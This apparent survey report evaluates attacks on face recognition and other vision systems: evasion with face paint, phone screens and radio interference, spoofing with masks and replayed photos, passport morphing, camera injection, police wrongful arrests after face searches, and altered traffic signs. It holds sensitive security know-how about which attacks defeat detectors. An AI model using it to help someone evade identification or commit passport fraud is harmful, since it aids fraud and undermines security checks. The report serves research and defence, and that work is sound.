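| New method without a smoothness penalty | 48% |
| New method with a smoothness penalty | 56% |

The researchers expected a screen to make the smoothness penalty (total variation) unnecessary, but on the real camera the version with the penalty did better, with 70 successes against 60. Five people are too few to establish whether the penalty helps. The team reports that the camera still recognised the person when the phone showed a blank screen or a random pattern, so covering part of the face does not explain the result. They give no rate for this control.

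The study is unusual because it combines live people, a commercial product and a measured success rate. It did not test the camera's own defences, and Leonenkova and colleagues do not name the camera or its maker, though they reported the findings to the manufacturer. The volunteers were authorised users making themselves unrecognisable, which only keeps them out at a locked door, but the same failure would help someone being searched for with a camera.

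Face paint is even cheaper. In *Adversarial Camouflage*, Borsukiewicz, Lunghi and colleagues (2026) searched for simple painted stripes and chevrons that would work on any face without being personalised. They painted 20 volunteers and took 1,120 photographs in good, consistent light, with different poses and at two distances. They then ran ten open face recognition models on the photographs.

Without paint, the models' average accuracy at recognising that two photographs showed the same person was 99.5%. A random pattern reduced it to 94.9%, and the best computed pattern to 80.2%. With the best computed pattern, accuracy fell to 48.7% for one version of FaceNet but stayed above 90% for all three models built on transformers, a newer type of neural network.

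Before painting anyone, the team tested the patterns on photographs that ChatGPT had edited to look painted. The most effective pattern cut average accuracy to 26.2% on those images. The same pattern also worked best on people who were actually painted, but it reduced accuracy much less.

Several volunteers also told the researchers that Face ID would not unlock their phones while they wore the paint. Borsukiewicz and colleagues suggest that phones may use stricter thresholds than their test did, so a smaller drop in similarity would cause a rejection. This is plausible, but they did not count the attempts or try a random pattern for comparison. It is also unclear whether the phones rejected the volunteers because the match failed or because the liveness check did.

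### Interference with the camera

An attacker can also disturb the camera's electronics instead of altering the face. In *Intentional Electromagnetic Interference Attacks on Facial Recognition*, Fitzsimmons and Czajka (2026) used radio signals to produce faint vertical lines in the picture from an unmodified Samsung phone. They displayed photographs of 50 people on a laptop screen and filmed them with the phone, with and without interference. They did not test live people, liveness checks or the phone's own face unlock.

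They ran seven matching programs on the videos. At a threshold meant to give a false match rate of 0.1%, the share of genuine comparisons that each program wrongly rejected changed as follows:

| Program | Without interference | With interference |
|---|---|---|
| DINOv3, a general-purpose image model | 0.66% | 100% |
| VeriLook, a commercial product | 0% | 22% |
| VGG-Face, SFace and GhostFaceNet | 5.2% to 6.1% | 7.6% to 8.4% |
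| Two InsightFace models | 0% | 0% |

The paper's headline figure of 100% applies only to DINOv3. The VeriLook result matters more for security, because VeriLook is commercial face recognition software. It failed on 11 of the 50 faces, and on every frame of those 11 videos. The two unaffected InsightFace models and GhostFaceNet all used ArcFace training, which the researchers recommend as a defence. They suggest that GhostFaceNet was more vulnerable because it is much smaller.

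The design of the test weakens these results. Fitzsimmons and Czajka compared frames from the same video with one another, whereas a phone compares a new picture with a stored one, usually taken without interference. They also set their thresholds using only 1,225 pairs of different people, so at a false match rate of 0.1%, the threshold depends on roughly one pair.

They also measured how often the interference made a program accept one person as another, and reported 96% for VGG-Face at a false match rate of 5%. That threshold is so loose that the figure means little. Even without interference, a face compared with 49 other people at that rate has a 92% chance of at least one false match, by the formula for database searches given earlier, if the comparisons are independent. The study shows that radio interference can spoil a picture enough to defeat some software, but not that an attacker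 could use it to unlock someone else's phone.

### A contest between attacks and defences

Results from different teams are hard to compare because each team chooses its own models and photographs. *Adversarial Attack Challenge for Secure Face Recognition 2025* (Tremoço, Medvedev and colleagues, 2025) describes a competition at the International Joint Conference on Biometrics (IJCB) in which every entry faced the same attacks. The organisers designed the attacks without access to the entries and kept the test pictures secret. They used only digital images, with no live people, liveness checks or products.

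In one part of the competition, entrants built software to recognise faces despite the attacks. The winner blurred each picture slightly before matching it, which removes some fine-grained patterns. Attacks still succeeded against it 30.84% of the time. The crudest attacks were the most successful. A grid of black lines drawn over the face, which requires no knowledge of any model, succeeded 71% of the time, while one of the more sophisticated attacks succeeded in only 14% of dodging attempts.

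The winner was also a fairly weak face recognition system. With the threshold set so that its two error rates were equal, each was 4.11% on unaltered pictures. The Iris ID algorithm mentioned earlier made far fewer errors, though on different photographs. The contest is therefore better evidence about the defences than about how often an attack would defeat a leading product.

In the other part, entrants had to spot altered pictures. The best entry missed 0.19% of them and wrongly flagged about 3.5% of the clean ones. Another entry labelled every picture as clean.

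Tremoço and colleagues conclude that dodging did more damage than impersonation, and their results support this for three of the four recognition entries. Against the winner, one type of attack succeeded 41% of the time at dodging and 20% at impersonation. Against the weakest entry, impersonation did more damage when the same attacks were used for both purposes. Dodging should usually be easier because the attacker only has to push a similarity score below the threshold, while an impersonator has to raise the score for one particular person above it.

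In the physical studies, live people evaded a commercial camera about half the time with a phone screen, and evaded several products with cheek patches. No live person wearing a computed pattern passed as someone else on a commercial product in these studies.

### Dodging for privacy

Many of the same researchers present dodging as a way to protect people. Sharif and colleagues give the example of a shopper who doesn't want merchants to identify her and who could plausibly blame any failure on the software. Ma and colleagues point to businesses that collect faces without consent. Borsukiewicz and colleagues mention people at legal protests and at civil or military parades. They also mention military uses, and the Luxembourg Army funded their work.

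The argument for evading face recognition is strongest where people have no other way to refuse it. They can choose not to set up face unlock on a phone, but they can't opt out of a stranger's camera on the street. Software that alters photographs before they go online doesn't protect them from pictures that other people take. On this view, a law-abiding passer-by wants the system to miss them, even though the same kind of miss can lose an investigator a lead.

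Critics could object that the paint protects wanted criminals equally well. Borsukiewicz and colleagues reply that criminals gain little from the paint, because covering the face is simpler and gives stronger anonymity. But protesters could cover their faces too, which weakens the case for them using the paint. The researchers accept that the paint can't provide complete anonymity, and say its purpose is to make mass surveillance more expensive.

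Anyone who relies on face paint for safety must escape recognition in every usable photograph. Suppose each photograph of a painted face still has an 80% chance of a match, close to the average in the test. If the chances were independent, the person would escape recognition in all of five photographs only about once in 3,000 times. The person's actual odds are better, because a model that fails to match a face once is more likely to fail on it again. But the owner of the photographs can search them again later with better software.

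Dodging can also cast suspicion on a bystander if the software gives that person's name instead of finding no match. Sharif and colleagues give this as a reason someone seeking privacy might prefer to avoid face detection altogether.

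## How often do photos, masks and blended faces pass as a real person?

An attacker needs no computation and no knowledge of the software to hold a printed photograph up to a camera, replay a video on a tablet or wear a silicone mask. A good photograph will usually match the person it shows, so presentation attack detection (PAD) has to stop these attacks.

Realistic masks are expensive and don't always match. *Robust Face Liveness Detection for Biometric Authentication using Single Image* (Raha and Chae, 2025) cites a 2018 test by Bhattacharjee and colleagues, in which custom silicone masks matched the people they imitated 58% of the time on one open face matcher, 42% on another and 23% on a third.

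### How software looks for a live face

Most PAD software is a neural network trained on pictures of live and fake faces. Raha and Chae, of the Japanese company Rakuten, trained a small one on about 3,500 images of each kind. They left a margin around some of the faces because a fake often has a strip of paper or screen around it. The network's two error rates averaged 2.7% when the team tested it on only ten people from its own dataset. The team filmed everyone in the dataset indoors, in normal light, with one type of tablet.

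Detectors can be much less accurate on unfamiliar images. Raha and Chae also cite a 2018 detector that estimated the depth of the face and the person's pulse from video. Its average error was about 28% on two collections of images it was not trained on.

Some detectors ask the user to blink or turn their head, and others use infrared light, depth sensors or flashing lights. Passive software analyses only a finished picture or video. A passport office might need passive software to check a portrait from a high-street shop, because the office doesn't control the shop's camera.

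### The two error rates

The attack presentation classification error rate (APCER) is the share of attacks that the software accepts as genuine. The bona fide presentation classification error rate (BPCER) is the share of genuine users that it rejects as fake. As with face matching, the software gives a score and somebody has to choose a threshold. Suppose a higher score means a more likely fake, and a tester tries 200 attacks and 1,000 genuine users:

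| Threshold | Attacks accepted | APCER | Genuine users rejected | BPCER |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.2 | 2 | 1% | 80 | 8% |
| 0.5 | 10 | 5% | 30 | 3% |
| 0.8 | 40 | 20% | 10 | 1% |

A vendor could truthfully claim that this hypothetical product catches 99% of attacks, or that it rejects only 1% of genuine users, but none of these settings achieves both.

The right setting depends on the use. *Face Analysis Technology Evaluation (FATE) Part 10* (Ngan, Grother and Hom, 2023) suggests that an airport gate, where nearly everyone is honest, would normally limit false rejections. A bank protecting accounts might instead limit missed attacks and accept more customer complaints.

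### What NIST found in 2023

Ngan and colleagues tested 82 passive, software-only algorithms from 45 developers on about 20,000 attacks and 21,000 genuine presentations, mostly still photographs. All 82 algorithms checked for impersonation, and 27 also checked for evasion, NIST's term for dodging. NIST used nine publicly documented types of attack but named only the three that several developers' algorithms detected well. It numbered the other six to show that some attacks work without revealing which ones.

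The table shows the share of attacks missed (APCER) when each algorithm wrongly rejected 1% of genuine photographs. "Best" is the result for the best single algorithm in that row, and "combined" is the result of adding the scores of four strong algorithms.

| Attack | Impersonation, best | Impersonation, combined | Evasion, best | Evasion, combined |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Photo or screen, with its frame visible | 0% | 0% | 0.9% | 0.1% |
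| Photo or screen, zoomed in | 0.5% | 0% | 6% | 15% |
| Flexible silicone mask | 0% | 0% | 5% | 1% |
| Protective face mask | Not tested | Not tested | 0% | 0% |
| Type 1 | 7% | 0.4% | 13% | 6.2% |
| Type 2 | Not tested | Not tested | 12% | 1% |
| Type 4 | 13% | 10% | 62% | 26% |
| Type 5 | Not tested | Not tested | 0% | 4% |
| Type 7 | 1.2% | 0.6% | 14% | 1.7% |
| Type 9 | Not tested | Not tested | 5.2% | 0.3% |

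In a test on 207 images of silicone masks, ten algorithms missed 6% or fewer when looking for impersonation, and the best missed none. If the images were independent, an algorithm with a true miss rate of up to about 1.4% could still plausibly miss none in a sample of this size.

The same masks were much harder to catch in the evasion test. An algorithm from CyberLink missed 1% of them when detecting impersonation and 60% when detecting evasion. A buyer who wants to stop people in disguise from entering a casino therefore can't rely on a test result for phone unlocking, even from the same developer.

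Error rates rose for every algorithm when zooming in on a photograph or screen hid its frame and the attacker's hands. In the impersonation test, the tenth-best algorithm missed 0.8% of these attacks with the frame visible and about 6% without it. This suggests that many detectors depend on the surroundings of the face, information that Raha and Chae deliberately gave their network.

The best results also overstate how well a typical algorithm performs. The median algorithm missed 90% of Type 1 impersonation attacks. With the threshold set to catch 99% of Type 4 attacks, even the best algorithm rejected 20% of genuine photographs. Mei Ngan, the NIST computer scientist who led the study, said in NIST's *What's Wrong With This Picture?* that some algorithms could catch two or three types of attack, but "none caught them all".

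An algorithm's ranking can depend heavily on the threshold. One of iProov's algorithms missed every Type 1 impersonation attack when NIST limited false rejections to 1%, which put it in joint last place. When NIST limited missed attacks to 1%, it came first, rejecting 6.9% of genuine photographs. It probably came last under the first limit because it failed to process 1.6% of the genuine photographs. NIST counted each failure as a rejection, so no useful threshold could bring its false rejection rate down to 1%.

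Combining four algorithms helped in every impersonation category where there was room for improvement. On Type 1, it cut the miss rate from 7% to 0.4%. It also helped against most evasion attacks, but made detection worse for Type 5 and for zoomed-in photographs. NIST chose the algorithms after seeing how well they did on these attacks, so the gain might be smaller on new ones. The four impersonation algorithms would take about 11 seconds per picture if run one after another on NIST's server.

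These algorithms date from early 2023, so today's products may perform better, or may encounter more convincing fakes. In April 2025, Grother announced plans to restart the test later that year with new images (*NIST's Face Recognition + Analysis Evaluations*).

### Two people on one passport

Presentation attack detection (PAD) at a border gate can't stop a morph, because the person in front of the camera is real and the fake is the blended photograph in the passport.

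Face recognition software can tell two people apart perfectly and still match a morph of their faces to both. As a simplified example, suppose one person's embedding is (1, 0) and the other's is (0, 1). Their similarity is 0, so the software easily tells them apart. A morph with an embedding halfway between them, in the direction (1, 1), has a similarity of 0.71 to each. If the threshold for a match is 0.4, both people match the morph. Real morphs blend pictures rather than embeddings, so their scores vary.

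NIST's results fit this explanation. At a 2026 workshop covered in Biometric Update's *NIST sees biometrics developers closing in on operational morph detection*, Ngan showed that five leading developers had greatly reduced their ordinary miss rates over seven years, but that their vulnerability to morphs had fallen little, if at all.

Blended faces often fool people too. According to Biometric Update's *Biometric face morph attack detection breakthroughs offer border security hope*, psychologist David Robertson told the same workshop that untrained observers accepted just over two-thirds of equal blends as photos of the person presenting them. Telling observers about morphs beforehand improved their results by only 10%. Robertson recommended choosing border staff who are naturally good at comparing unfamiliar faces.

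Morph detectors come in two kinds. A single-image detector examines only the suspect photograph, usually for traces left by blending software. A two-image detector compares the face in the suspect photograph with the face in a trusted one, such as a photograph taken at the border gate.

Single-image detectors have become much better at spotting morphs since 2020. Ngan, Grother and colleagues (2020) reported in *Face Recognition Vendor Test (FRVT) Part 4* that these detectors generally missed more than 88% of morphs at a false alarm rate of 1%. In August 2025, NIST put the best detection rate at up to 100% when the detector had trained on morphs made with the same software, but the rate could fall to well below 40% for unfamiliar software. A criminal can choose the software, so the lower figure is more useful for planning.

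The best two-image detectors were more consistent, catching 72% to 90% of morphs across different types. In *Face Analysis Technology Evaluation (FATE) MORPH 4B*, Ngan and Grother (2025) explain that these detectors usually build on face recognition, so they depend less on traces left by a particular morphing program. At the 2026 workshop, Ngan reported that one leading two-image algorithm currently detects about 72% of morphs, with one false alarm per 100 genuine photographs.

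Even that false alarm rate may be too high for a busy airport. If one traveller in 10,000 carries a morph, the detector would catch that person about 72% of the time but also stop roughly 100 honest travellers, so only about one alarm in 140 would be correct. NIST's *FATE MORPH*, an ongoing test with results updated in January 2026, compares detectors at a stricter false alarm rate of 0.3%. Ngan suggested running detectors in the background at first and investigating flagged cases afterwards.

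Many passport offices can also look for morphs by searching their own photograph databases. Searching with a morph may bring up two different people, or match an old photograph of the applicant less strongly than a new portrait should. In 2022, NIST tested this with one genuine photograph of each person on file. At a false alarm rate of 1%, the best method caught 92% of morphs when both people in the morph were in the database and 77% when only the applicant was.

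Ngan and Grother think it is more effective to keep morphs out of the system altogether, ideally by having a trusted official photograph each applicant in person. Germany's government has moved in this direction by adopting a law that requires applicants to have their picture taken at the passport office or submit a digital one taken by a photographer, according to Biometric Update's *Germany bans passport photo morphing to prevent biometric spoofs at border checks*.

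### How many morphs are in use?

Criminals have used morphs. Slovenian police said in 2021 that they had seen more than 40 cases, according to Biometric Update's *Morphing attack detection for face biometric spoofs needs more generalization datasets*. A professional service had supplied Slovenian passports to Albanians who wanted to travel to Canada. According to a Slovenian official cited in Biometric Update's *Bias and morphing remain challenges in face biometrics but measures are improving*, several passengers on one flight in 2020 passed through automated gates before a Polish border guard caught one of them, and customers paid between €15,000 and €30,000.

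Estimates of the wider total are hard to reconcile. Science Norway reports that border inspectors around Europe have discovered more than 1,000 morphed passports. But Biometric Update's *iMARS workshop reveals progress and incident growth in face image morphing* describes a survey of 20 agencies in 19 countries, in which about half had never found a morph and the rest had found between one and five. The survey may have missed the agencies with the most cases, and the two sources may count differently. Both figures cover only morphs that somebody noticed. Most of the agencies' discoveries came from human inspection, and Ngan and Grother say the true prevalence is unknown.

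### The Ghost Attack

Fitzsimmons and Czajka (2026), in *Ghost Attack*, combined two faces in front of the camera instead of in a photo editor. They used Pepper's Ghost, a nineteenth-century stage illusion, to lay one person's face over another's with a reflection in glass. They filmed 100 identities and ran the videos through five open face matchers, three presentation attack detection (PAD) models and four morph detectors.

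The underlying faces were photographs on a laptop screen, not live people, which matters most for the PAD results. The table gives the share of frames that each model accepted as live.

| PAD model | No reflection | Strong reflection |
|---|---|---|
| MobileNetV2 | 94% | 96% |
| DeepPixBiS | 90% | 80% |
| DeepFace | 95% | 88% |

Fitzsimmons and Czajka treat the faces without a reflection as genuine, although a photograph on a laptop is itself a presentation attack. They argue that live subjects would not change their conclusions, since the matchers recognised the laptop images well and the detectors rarely flagged them. But two of the three PAD models had trained on collections that include screen replays, and they still accepted at least 90% of the laptop faces. Adding the reflection made two of the three models slightly more likely to flag the faces. Because the models had already failed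 to detect the laptop photographs without it, the test can't show whether the reflection would get a live attacker past a detector that works.

The morph detectors missed between 16% and 61% of frames at a false alarm rate of 3%. They had accepted all the laptop faces without a reflection, so the laptop is less of a problem here. However, the researchers trained all four detectors themselves because they could not access the published ones.

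The reflection stopped face matchers from recognising the original person much more often than it made that person pass as the intended target. Four of the five matchers recognised every face without a reflection, but only 56% to 62% across all the sampled frames, which had reflections of varying strength. At a false match rate (FMR) of 5%, the same loose setting as in the same researchers' radio interference study, no matcher accepted the face as the intended target in more than 9.3% of frames.

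The paper's highest impersonation figure, 32.75% for ArcFace, consists mostly of matches to a third person who was in neither picture. At a false match rate of 1%, ArcFace never matched the intended target. A newer matcher, buffalo_l, had a more worrying result at the same setting, matching the target in 7.3% of frames and in at least one frame in 27 of the 100 videos. A system that checks many frames and needs only one match would give the attacker repeated chances.

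Fitzsimmons and Czajka say the attack defeats all three kinds of software at once, but they report a separate rate for each rather than the share of frames that passed every check. They also did not test commercial products or cameras with dedicated depth sensors. The study is reasonable evidence that a reflection can disrupt open face matchers, but weak evidence that someone could use a reflection to get into another person's account.

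### Bypassing the camera

An attacker can also bypass the camera by feeding a recorded or computer-generated video straight into an app, which NIST calls an injection attack. A bank that checks a customer's face remotely receives only data from the customer's device, and may not be able to tell whether the video came from a real camera or from software imitating one.

A clean recording of the victim has no paper edge, screen frame or mask for PAD software to find. Ngan and colleagues excluded injection from their 2023 test, so an algorithm that caught every photograph and mask might still offer no protection against it. Their official warning called injection a particular concern on personal devices but gave no estimate of how often it happens. Successful attacks would be hard to count, because a convincing one leaves the bank with what looks like an ordinary video of its customer.

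For passport photographs, Ngan and Grother suggest secure apps that check for both injection and presentation attacks, or photo booths that send pictures directly to the agency without giving the user access to the file. They still trust both options less than a photograph taken in front of an official.

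## How do face searches lead police to the wrong person?

Police usually run a face search after a crime, using whatever picture of the suspect they have. The search can go wrong even if nobody tries to deceive the software. The software ranks the faces in a database by how closely they resemble the picture, so some face always comes first, even if the culprit is not in the database. Police can arrest an innocent person if they treat that resemblance as an identification and then rely on further evidence that depends on the same resemblance.

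### From a still to an arrest

The picture may come from a shop's security camera, a phone or social media. The list of candidates can contain dozens or hundreds of faces, and at most one of those people is the culprit.

A person then chooses a candidate from the list. This step is supposed to catch the software's mistakes, but it is not very reliable. The *First Amended Complaint* (2026), from a lawsuit backed by the American Civil Liberties Union, puts the average error rate of professional face examiners at about 30% on simulated search tasks. The complaint also warns of automation bias, the tendency to trust a computer's answer over one's own judgment. A precise-looking score makes this bias worse because it suggests scientific certainty.

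Next, an officer may show a witness the candidate's photograph among photographs of other people (fillers). The software picked the candidate because he looks like the culprit, while the police picked the fillers because they look like the candidate. Even an innocent candidate is therefore likely to resemble the culprit more than the fillers do.

When a witness picks the suspect from a lineup, the pick is weaker evidence if police found him through a face search, because the search selects people who look like the culprit. To illustrate with invented numbers, suppose the suspect has a 50% chance of being guilty before the lineup, and a witness picks a guilty suspect 80% of the time. If a tip led police to an innocent suspect, he may look little like the culprit, and the witness might pick him only 10% of the time. A pick would then raise the chance of guilt from 50% to 0.8/(0.8 + 0.1), or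 89%. If a face search led police to an innocent suspect, the witness might pick him 60% of the time, and a pick would raise the chance of guilt only to 0.8/(0.8 + 0.6), or 57%.

Evidence that doesn't depend on the suspect's appearance avoids this problem. Bank records, phone locations and licence plate readers can show where someone was. But a judge deciding on an arrest warrant sees only what the officer includes in the application.

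### Robert Dillon

In November 2023, a man at a McDonald's in Jacksonville Beach, Florida, repeatedly asked a girl under 12 to leave with him. Police arrested Robert Dillon for this in August 2024. He lived more than 300 miles away and said he had never been to the town. Prosecutors dropped the case weeks later, according to ABC News' *Man sues law enforcement* (2026). The details below come mainly from Dillon's complaint and are allegations not yet tested in court.

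The picture was very poor. An officer had used his phone to photograph a computer screen showing the restaurant's security footage. The suspect's face was partly in shadow and turned away from the camera. Dillon's lawyers believe the police searched with these photographs and never exported a clean image from the video.

A sergeant at the Jacksonville Sheriff's Office ran the search and reported "a 93% match on facial features" to the investigator in Jacksonville Beach. Like the scores described earlier, this figure is not the probability that Dillon was the man in the footage. The complaint does not establish which software the sergeant used. His office had access to a Florida database called FACES, which held more than 38.5 million images in 2022. At a false match rate of one in a million, searching that many images would produce about 38 false matches on average.

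The investigator phoned Dillon the same day. Dillon denied everything and described a scar running from his hairline to his nose. In January 2024, another officer showed six photographs to the restaurant's manager, who had been working that night but was busy and had not followed the whole encounter. The manager wrote that she was 100% sure the man was Dillon.

The investigator already had good reasons for doubt. The manager had described the suspect as a regular customer, but Dillon lived 300 miles away. A search of licence plate readers found neither of Dillon's vehicles in the county on the day of the incident or on the days before and after. According to the complaint, the warrant application included the 93% figure and the lineup but left out the plate search, the phone call, the distance and the manager's remark about a regular customer. It also alleges that the police never asked McDonald's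 for records of the suspect's order, which he had probably placed online.

The record does not show whether the picture or the software contributed more to the search returning Dillon's name. The complaint alleges that the sergeant did not tell the investigator how many candidates the search had returned or how the others had scored. If the culprit was in the database, either the software ranked Dillon above him or the sergeant passed over him. If he was not, the software may have worked as intended by finding a lookalike. If the allegations are true, the human errors are much better documented.

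The Pinellas County Sheriff's Office, which runs FACES, blamed the arresting officer. It told ABC News that results are "never 'matches'" and that its training requires an independent investigation. Dillon's original lawsuit named Pinellas as a defendant, but the amended complaint of July 2026 does not. The two Jacksonville agencies declined to comment.

### Angela Lipps

In July 2025, US marshals in Tennessee arrested Angela Lipps, 50, for bank thefts around Fargo, North Dakota. She had never been to North Dakota, according to the lawsuit described in ABC News' *Grandmother falsely accused of bank theft after alleged AI facial recognition match* (2026). Prosecutors dropped the charges after her lawyer produced bank records showing she had been in Tennessee at the time.

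Accounts of her time in jail differ because some count only part of it. TechSpot's *Grandmother jailed for six months after facial recognition mistake* (2026) reports that she spent 108 days in a Tennessee jail before her transfer to North Dakota, where she was released on Christmas Eve. In total, she was held for between five and six months. Some of her time in Tennessee was also spent resolving alleged probation violations from an unrelated case, so it is unclear how much of her detention resulted from the face search alone.

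The thief had used a fake identity card, and an investigator in the neighbouring city of West Fargo searched with the photograph on it rather than a surveillance still. The software returned a picture of Lipps from social media.

It is especially hard to say what failed in this case because a fake card may not show its user's own face. If the photograph showed another woman, or was an altered picture of Lipps, even a perfect face search would have led police away from the thief. If it showed the thief, the software confused two people. The published accounts of the lawsuit do not make clear which of these happened.

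The lawsuit identifies specific decisions by police. According to TechSpot, it alleges that West Fargo police thought the result was not enough to support charges, but a Fargo detective pursued charges anyway. He allegedly did not disclose that the search had used the photograph on the fake card. Lipps also differed from the woman in the bank's footage in build, facial features and tattoos, according to the lawsuit. The detective is not accused of running the search himself. *Tennessee woman sues Fargo, city detective over AI-aided arrest* (Ratanpal, 2026) reports that Fargo's police chief at the time admitted errors in March 2026 and that the city declined to comment on the lawsuit.

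### Alain Vizcay Osorio

Police in Florence, Kentucky, jailed Alain Vizcay Osorio on suspicion of trying to cash a fraudulent cheque. Prosecutors dropped the charges after he showed he had not been at the bank. In early November 2026, federal judge S. Chad Meredith refused to dismiss Vizcay Osorio's lawsuit against the detective. ID Tech's *Judge Lets Wrongful-Arrest Suit Over Face Recognition Match Proceed* (2026) quotes the ruling, which held that the Constitution forbids arrests based only on "an uncorroborated conclusion by AI".

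The judge also found "good reason" to believe that no warrant would have been issued if the detective had fully explained how he identified Osorio. At this stage of the case, the judge has denied the detective qualified immunity, a legal protection for officials. The detective denies wrongdoing, and the court has not yet decided whether he is liable.

Much less is public about the search itself. ID Tech's account does not describe the picture, the software, the score or the other candidates, so readers can't tell from it whether a poor image or a weak algorithm produced the match. The ruling did not depend on that question. Even an accurate algorithm can return a lookalike, and the judge objected to an arrest based on the match alone.

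In an Ohio criminal case, a trial court excluded evidence after a dispute over a detective's undisclosed use of face recognition. An appeals court reversed that decision in September 2025, according to the ACLU of Ohio's *State v. Tolbert (amicus)*.

### What NIST's search tests cover

NIST reports the results of its one-to-many tests separately for each type of photograph, because an algorithm that does well on mugshots may do much worse on less controlled pictures. NIST (2021) searched mugshots against other mugshots, low-quality webcam pictures against mugshots, and photographs from airport immigration lanes and registered-traveller kiosks against portraits close to passport standard.

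In August 2026, IDEMIA Public Security (2026) announced that it had come first in most of NIST's search tests, including one against mugshots of 12 million people. A ranking doesn't show how often the software makes mistakes, or how well it would handle Dillon's picture, since people at a kiosk or in an immigration lane are usually close to a camera meant to photograph faces. As Grother's example of a tiny face showed, a poor picture can cause false matches as well as misses.

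An advertised error rate may not cover searches in which the culprit isn't in the database. The company Innovatrics, for example, advertises its NIST results as miss rates "at Rank 1", meaning how often the right person fails to come first in searches for people who are in the database.

Error rates also differ between groups. In the one-to-one results described earlier, the same threshold produced about 220 times as many false matches among older Nigerian women as among young Polish men. A police search compares the picture with a whole database, so such a difference can make lookalikes far more common for some suspects than for others.

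### Britain's tests of police software

The National Physical Laboratory (NPL), Britain's measurement institute, tested the Cognitec program that police use to search the Police National Database, and the Home Office published the results in December 2025. The table gives the false positive identification rate for each group. The last column applies that rate to 10,000 searches for people who are not in the database.

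| Person searched for | Rate | Searches with a false match |
|---|---|---|
| White | 0.04% | 4 |
| Asian | 4.0% | 400 |
| Black | 5.5% | 550 |

False match rates were about 100 times as high for Asian people as for white people, and nearly 140 times as high for Black people, based on figures from Quinn, a journalist who covered the test. According to a news story in the AI Incident Database, these rates apply to a lower threshold setting, so a stricter setting would reduce them.

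Wilding and Boffey report in *UK police forces lobbied to use biased facial recognition technology* that forces resisted a stricter setting, complaining that this more accurate version of the system gave them fewer potential suspects. Their objection is understandable from an investigator's point of view, because a stricter threshold removes some genuine leads along with the false ones. But the NPL's figures show that the extra false leads were distributed very unevenly, which a force would not notice if it counted only leads.

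The software was also old. Cognitec released this version in 2020 and has updated it several times since, according to Biometric Update's *UK facial recognition bias report reveals Home Office using outdated Cognitec software*. The results are strong evidence about a system British police were still using, but weak evidence about the best current algorithms.

The Home Office says it has since bought a new algorithm with "no statistically significant" bias, but a test with too few searches could miss a large bias. Suppose an algorithm wrongly returned a match in one of 1,000 searches for white people and four of 1,000 for Black people. The second rate would be four times the first, but the difference would not be statistically significant because a gap of three searches could easily be due to chance.

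### Counting wrongful arrests

In July 2026, the ACLU counted 15 known wrongful arrests after face searches in the United States. In more than half of them, a witness picked the wrong person from a lineup, which fits the lookalike problem described above.

Police are known to have wrongly arrested at least 17 people after a false face match. Dillon's complaint names 14, including him, but leaves out Osorio and Jason Killinger, whose case appears in Biometric Update's *Lawsuit alleges systemic misuse of facial recognition by Reno police*. The officer who arrested Killinger testified that the arrest should never have happened without corroboration. Another case came to light after the complaint, when Payne (2026) described the arrest of a 38-year-old man in Jacksonville in *How AI-powered bungling by Florida cops cost a father his freedom*.

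This excludes Willie Allen Lynch, whom Jacksonville police arrested in 2015 over a $50 drug sale. He maintained that the software had identified the wrong man, but the courts denied him the records he needed to challenge it.

The 17 wrongful arrests can't be converted into an error rate because the United States has no national record of how many arrests relied on a face search. The rate would be 0.17% if there had been 10,000 such arrests and 0.0017% if there had been a million. Both figures would be too low if some wrongful arrests are still unknown.

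Some wrongful arrests are probably missing from the count of known cases, because cases can take years to become public. Christopher Gatlin's arrest in St. Louis in August 2021 became public in January 2025. Kimberlee Williams, who lived in Oklahoma, was arrested on behalf of Maryland police in June 2021, but her case was not reported until April 2026. People with a clear alibi and a good lawyer are more likely to appear in the count than people who couldn't prove where they were.

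The known cases may also cluster where reporters and lawyers have looked for them. At least three of the 17 involved the Jacksonville Sheriff's Office. This may reflect poor practice there, closer scrutiny, or both.

Williams's case also shows that organizations other than the police can run face searches. The ACLU (2026) quotes a memo from a bank's fraud investigator, who told a Maryland detective that an alert based on face recognition had suggested Williams as the suspect. The investigator had then compared her arrest photographs with stills from the bank. A count of police searches would miss a case like this.

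### The police case for face search

Police describe face search as a source of leads, like tips from the public. When investigators have a picture but no name, a list of ten candidates can be useful even if nine are wrong, as long as they can rule out the innocent ones easily and without arresting them. In Dillon's case, the plate reader search took three days and pointed towards his innocence. Sarah Jones, Britain's policing minister, has called the technology the biggest breakthrough since DNA matching.

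The best evidence in favour of police use comes from live face recognition, in which cameras compare passers-by with a watchlist and alert officers to possible matches. POST, which briefs the UK Parliament on science and technology, reports that London's Metropolitan Police had 2,077 alerts in 2024–25. Of these, 2,067 were correct, and they led to 962 arrests. The other ten, about 0.5%, were false.

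POST also gives a false positive rate of 0.0003%, meaning that roughly one in 330,000 scanned faces set off a false alert. This implies that the cameras scanned about 3.3 million faces. An officer deciding whether to stop someone needs to know the share of alerts that were wrong, which was one in 208.

These results are much better than one might expect from the wrongful arrests, partly because of the setting. Officers are nearby when an alert comes in, so they can compare the person with the watchlist photograph, ask for a name and let them go if the match is wrong. In a search after a crime, a mistake may be repeated in emails and a warrant application for months before anyone meets the suspect.

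The London figures don't show how many wanted people walked past the cameras unnoticed, how many of the 962 arrests led to a conviction, or how many of those arrested the police would have found without the cameras. Ten false alerts are also too few for a reliable comparison between ethnic groups.

There is less evidence about the benefits of searches after a crime. Police in England and Wales ran 252,798 such searches in 2024, according to POST. Officers evidently find the tool useful enough to use often, but this count doesn't measure how many cases it solved. To measure that, forces would have to record how many searches led to a suspect whom independent evidence then confirmed, and how many led to an innocent person.

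## Do altered signs and projected images fool cars on the road?

Many new cars have a sign reader, in which a camera behind the windscreen films the road and software shows the road signs it detects on the dashboard. Wang, Xie and colleagues (2024), in *Revisiting Physical-World Adversarial Attack on Traffic Sign Recognition*, found evidence of sign readers at 13 of the 15 best-selling car brands in the United States. Some only inform the driver, while others, such as Tesla's, can also make the car react.

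Researchers have altered signs to fool sign-recognition software since at least 2017, but they have mostly tested their attacks on models in a laboratory. When Wang and colleagues tested four commercially available cars with three published attacks meant to hide signs, nearly all the attempts failed. Later tests suggest that it is much easier to make a car report a sign that isn't there. This is partly because many sign readers keep a sign in memory after detecting it.

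### From stickers to phantoms

In 2018, Kevin Eykholt and colleagues used printed stickers to hide a stop sign from an object detector whose inner workings they knew. According to figures collected by Wang and colleagues, the stickers succeeded 63.5% of the time on that detector and 18.9% of the time on one they were not designed for. The researchers did not test a car's own sign reader.

In *Fooling a Real Car with Adversarial Traffic Signs* (2019), Morgulis, Kreines and colleagues at Harman, a car electronics company, used altered speed limit signs to fool a car whose software they could not access. They designed the signs using their own model, with patterns only in shades of grey so that they looked like wear or sun damage.

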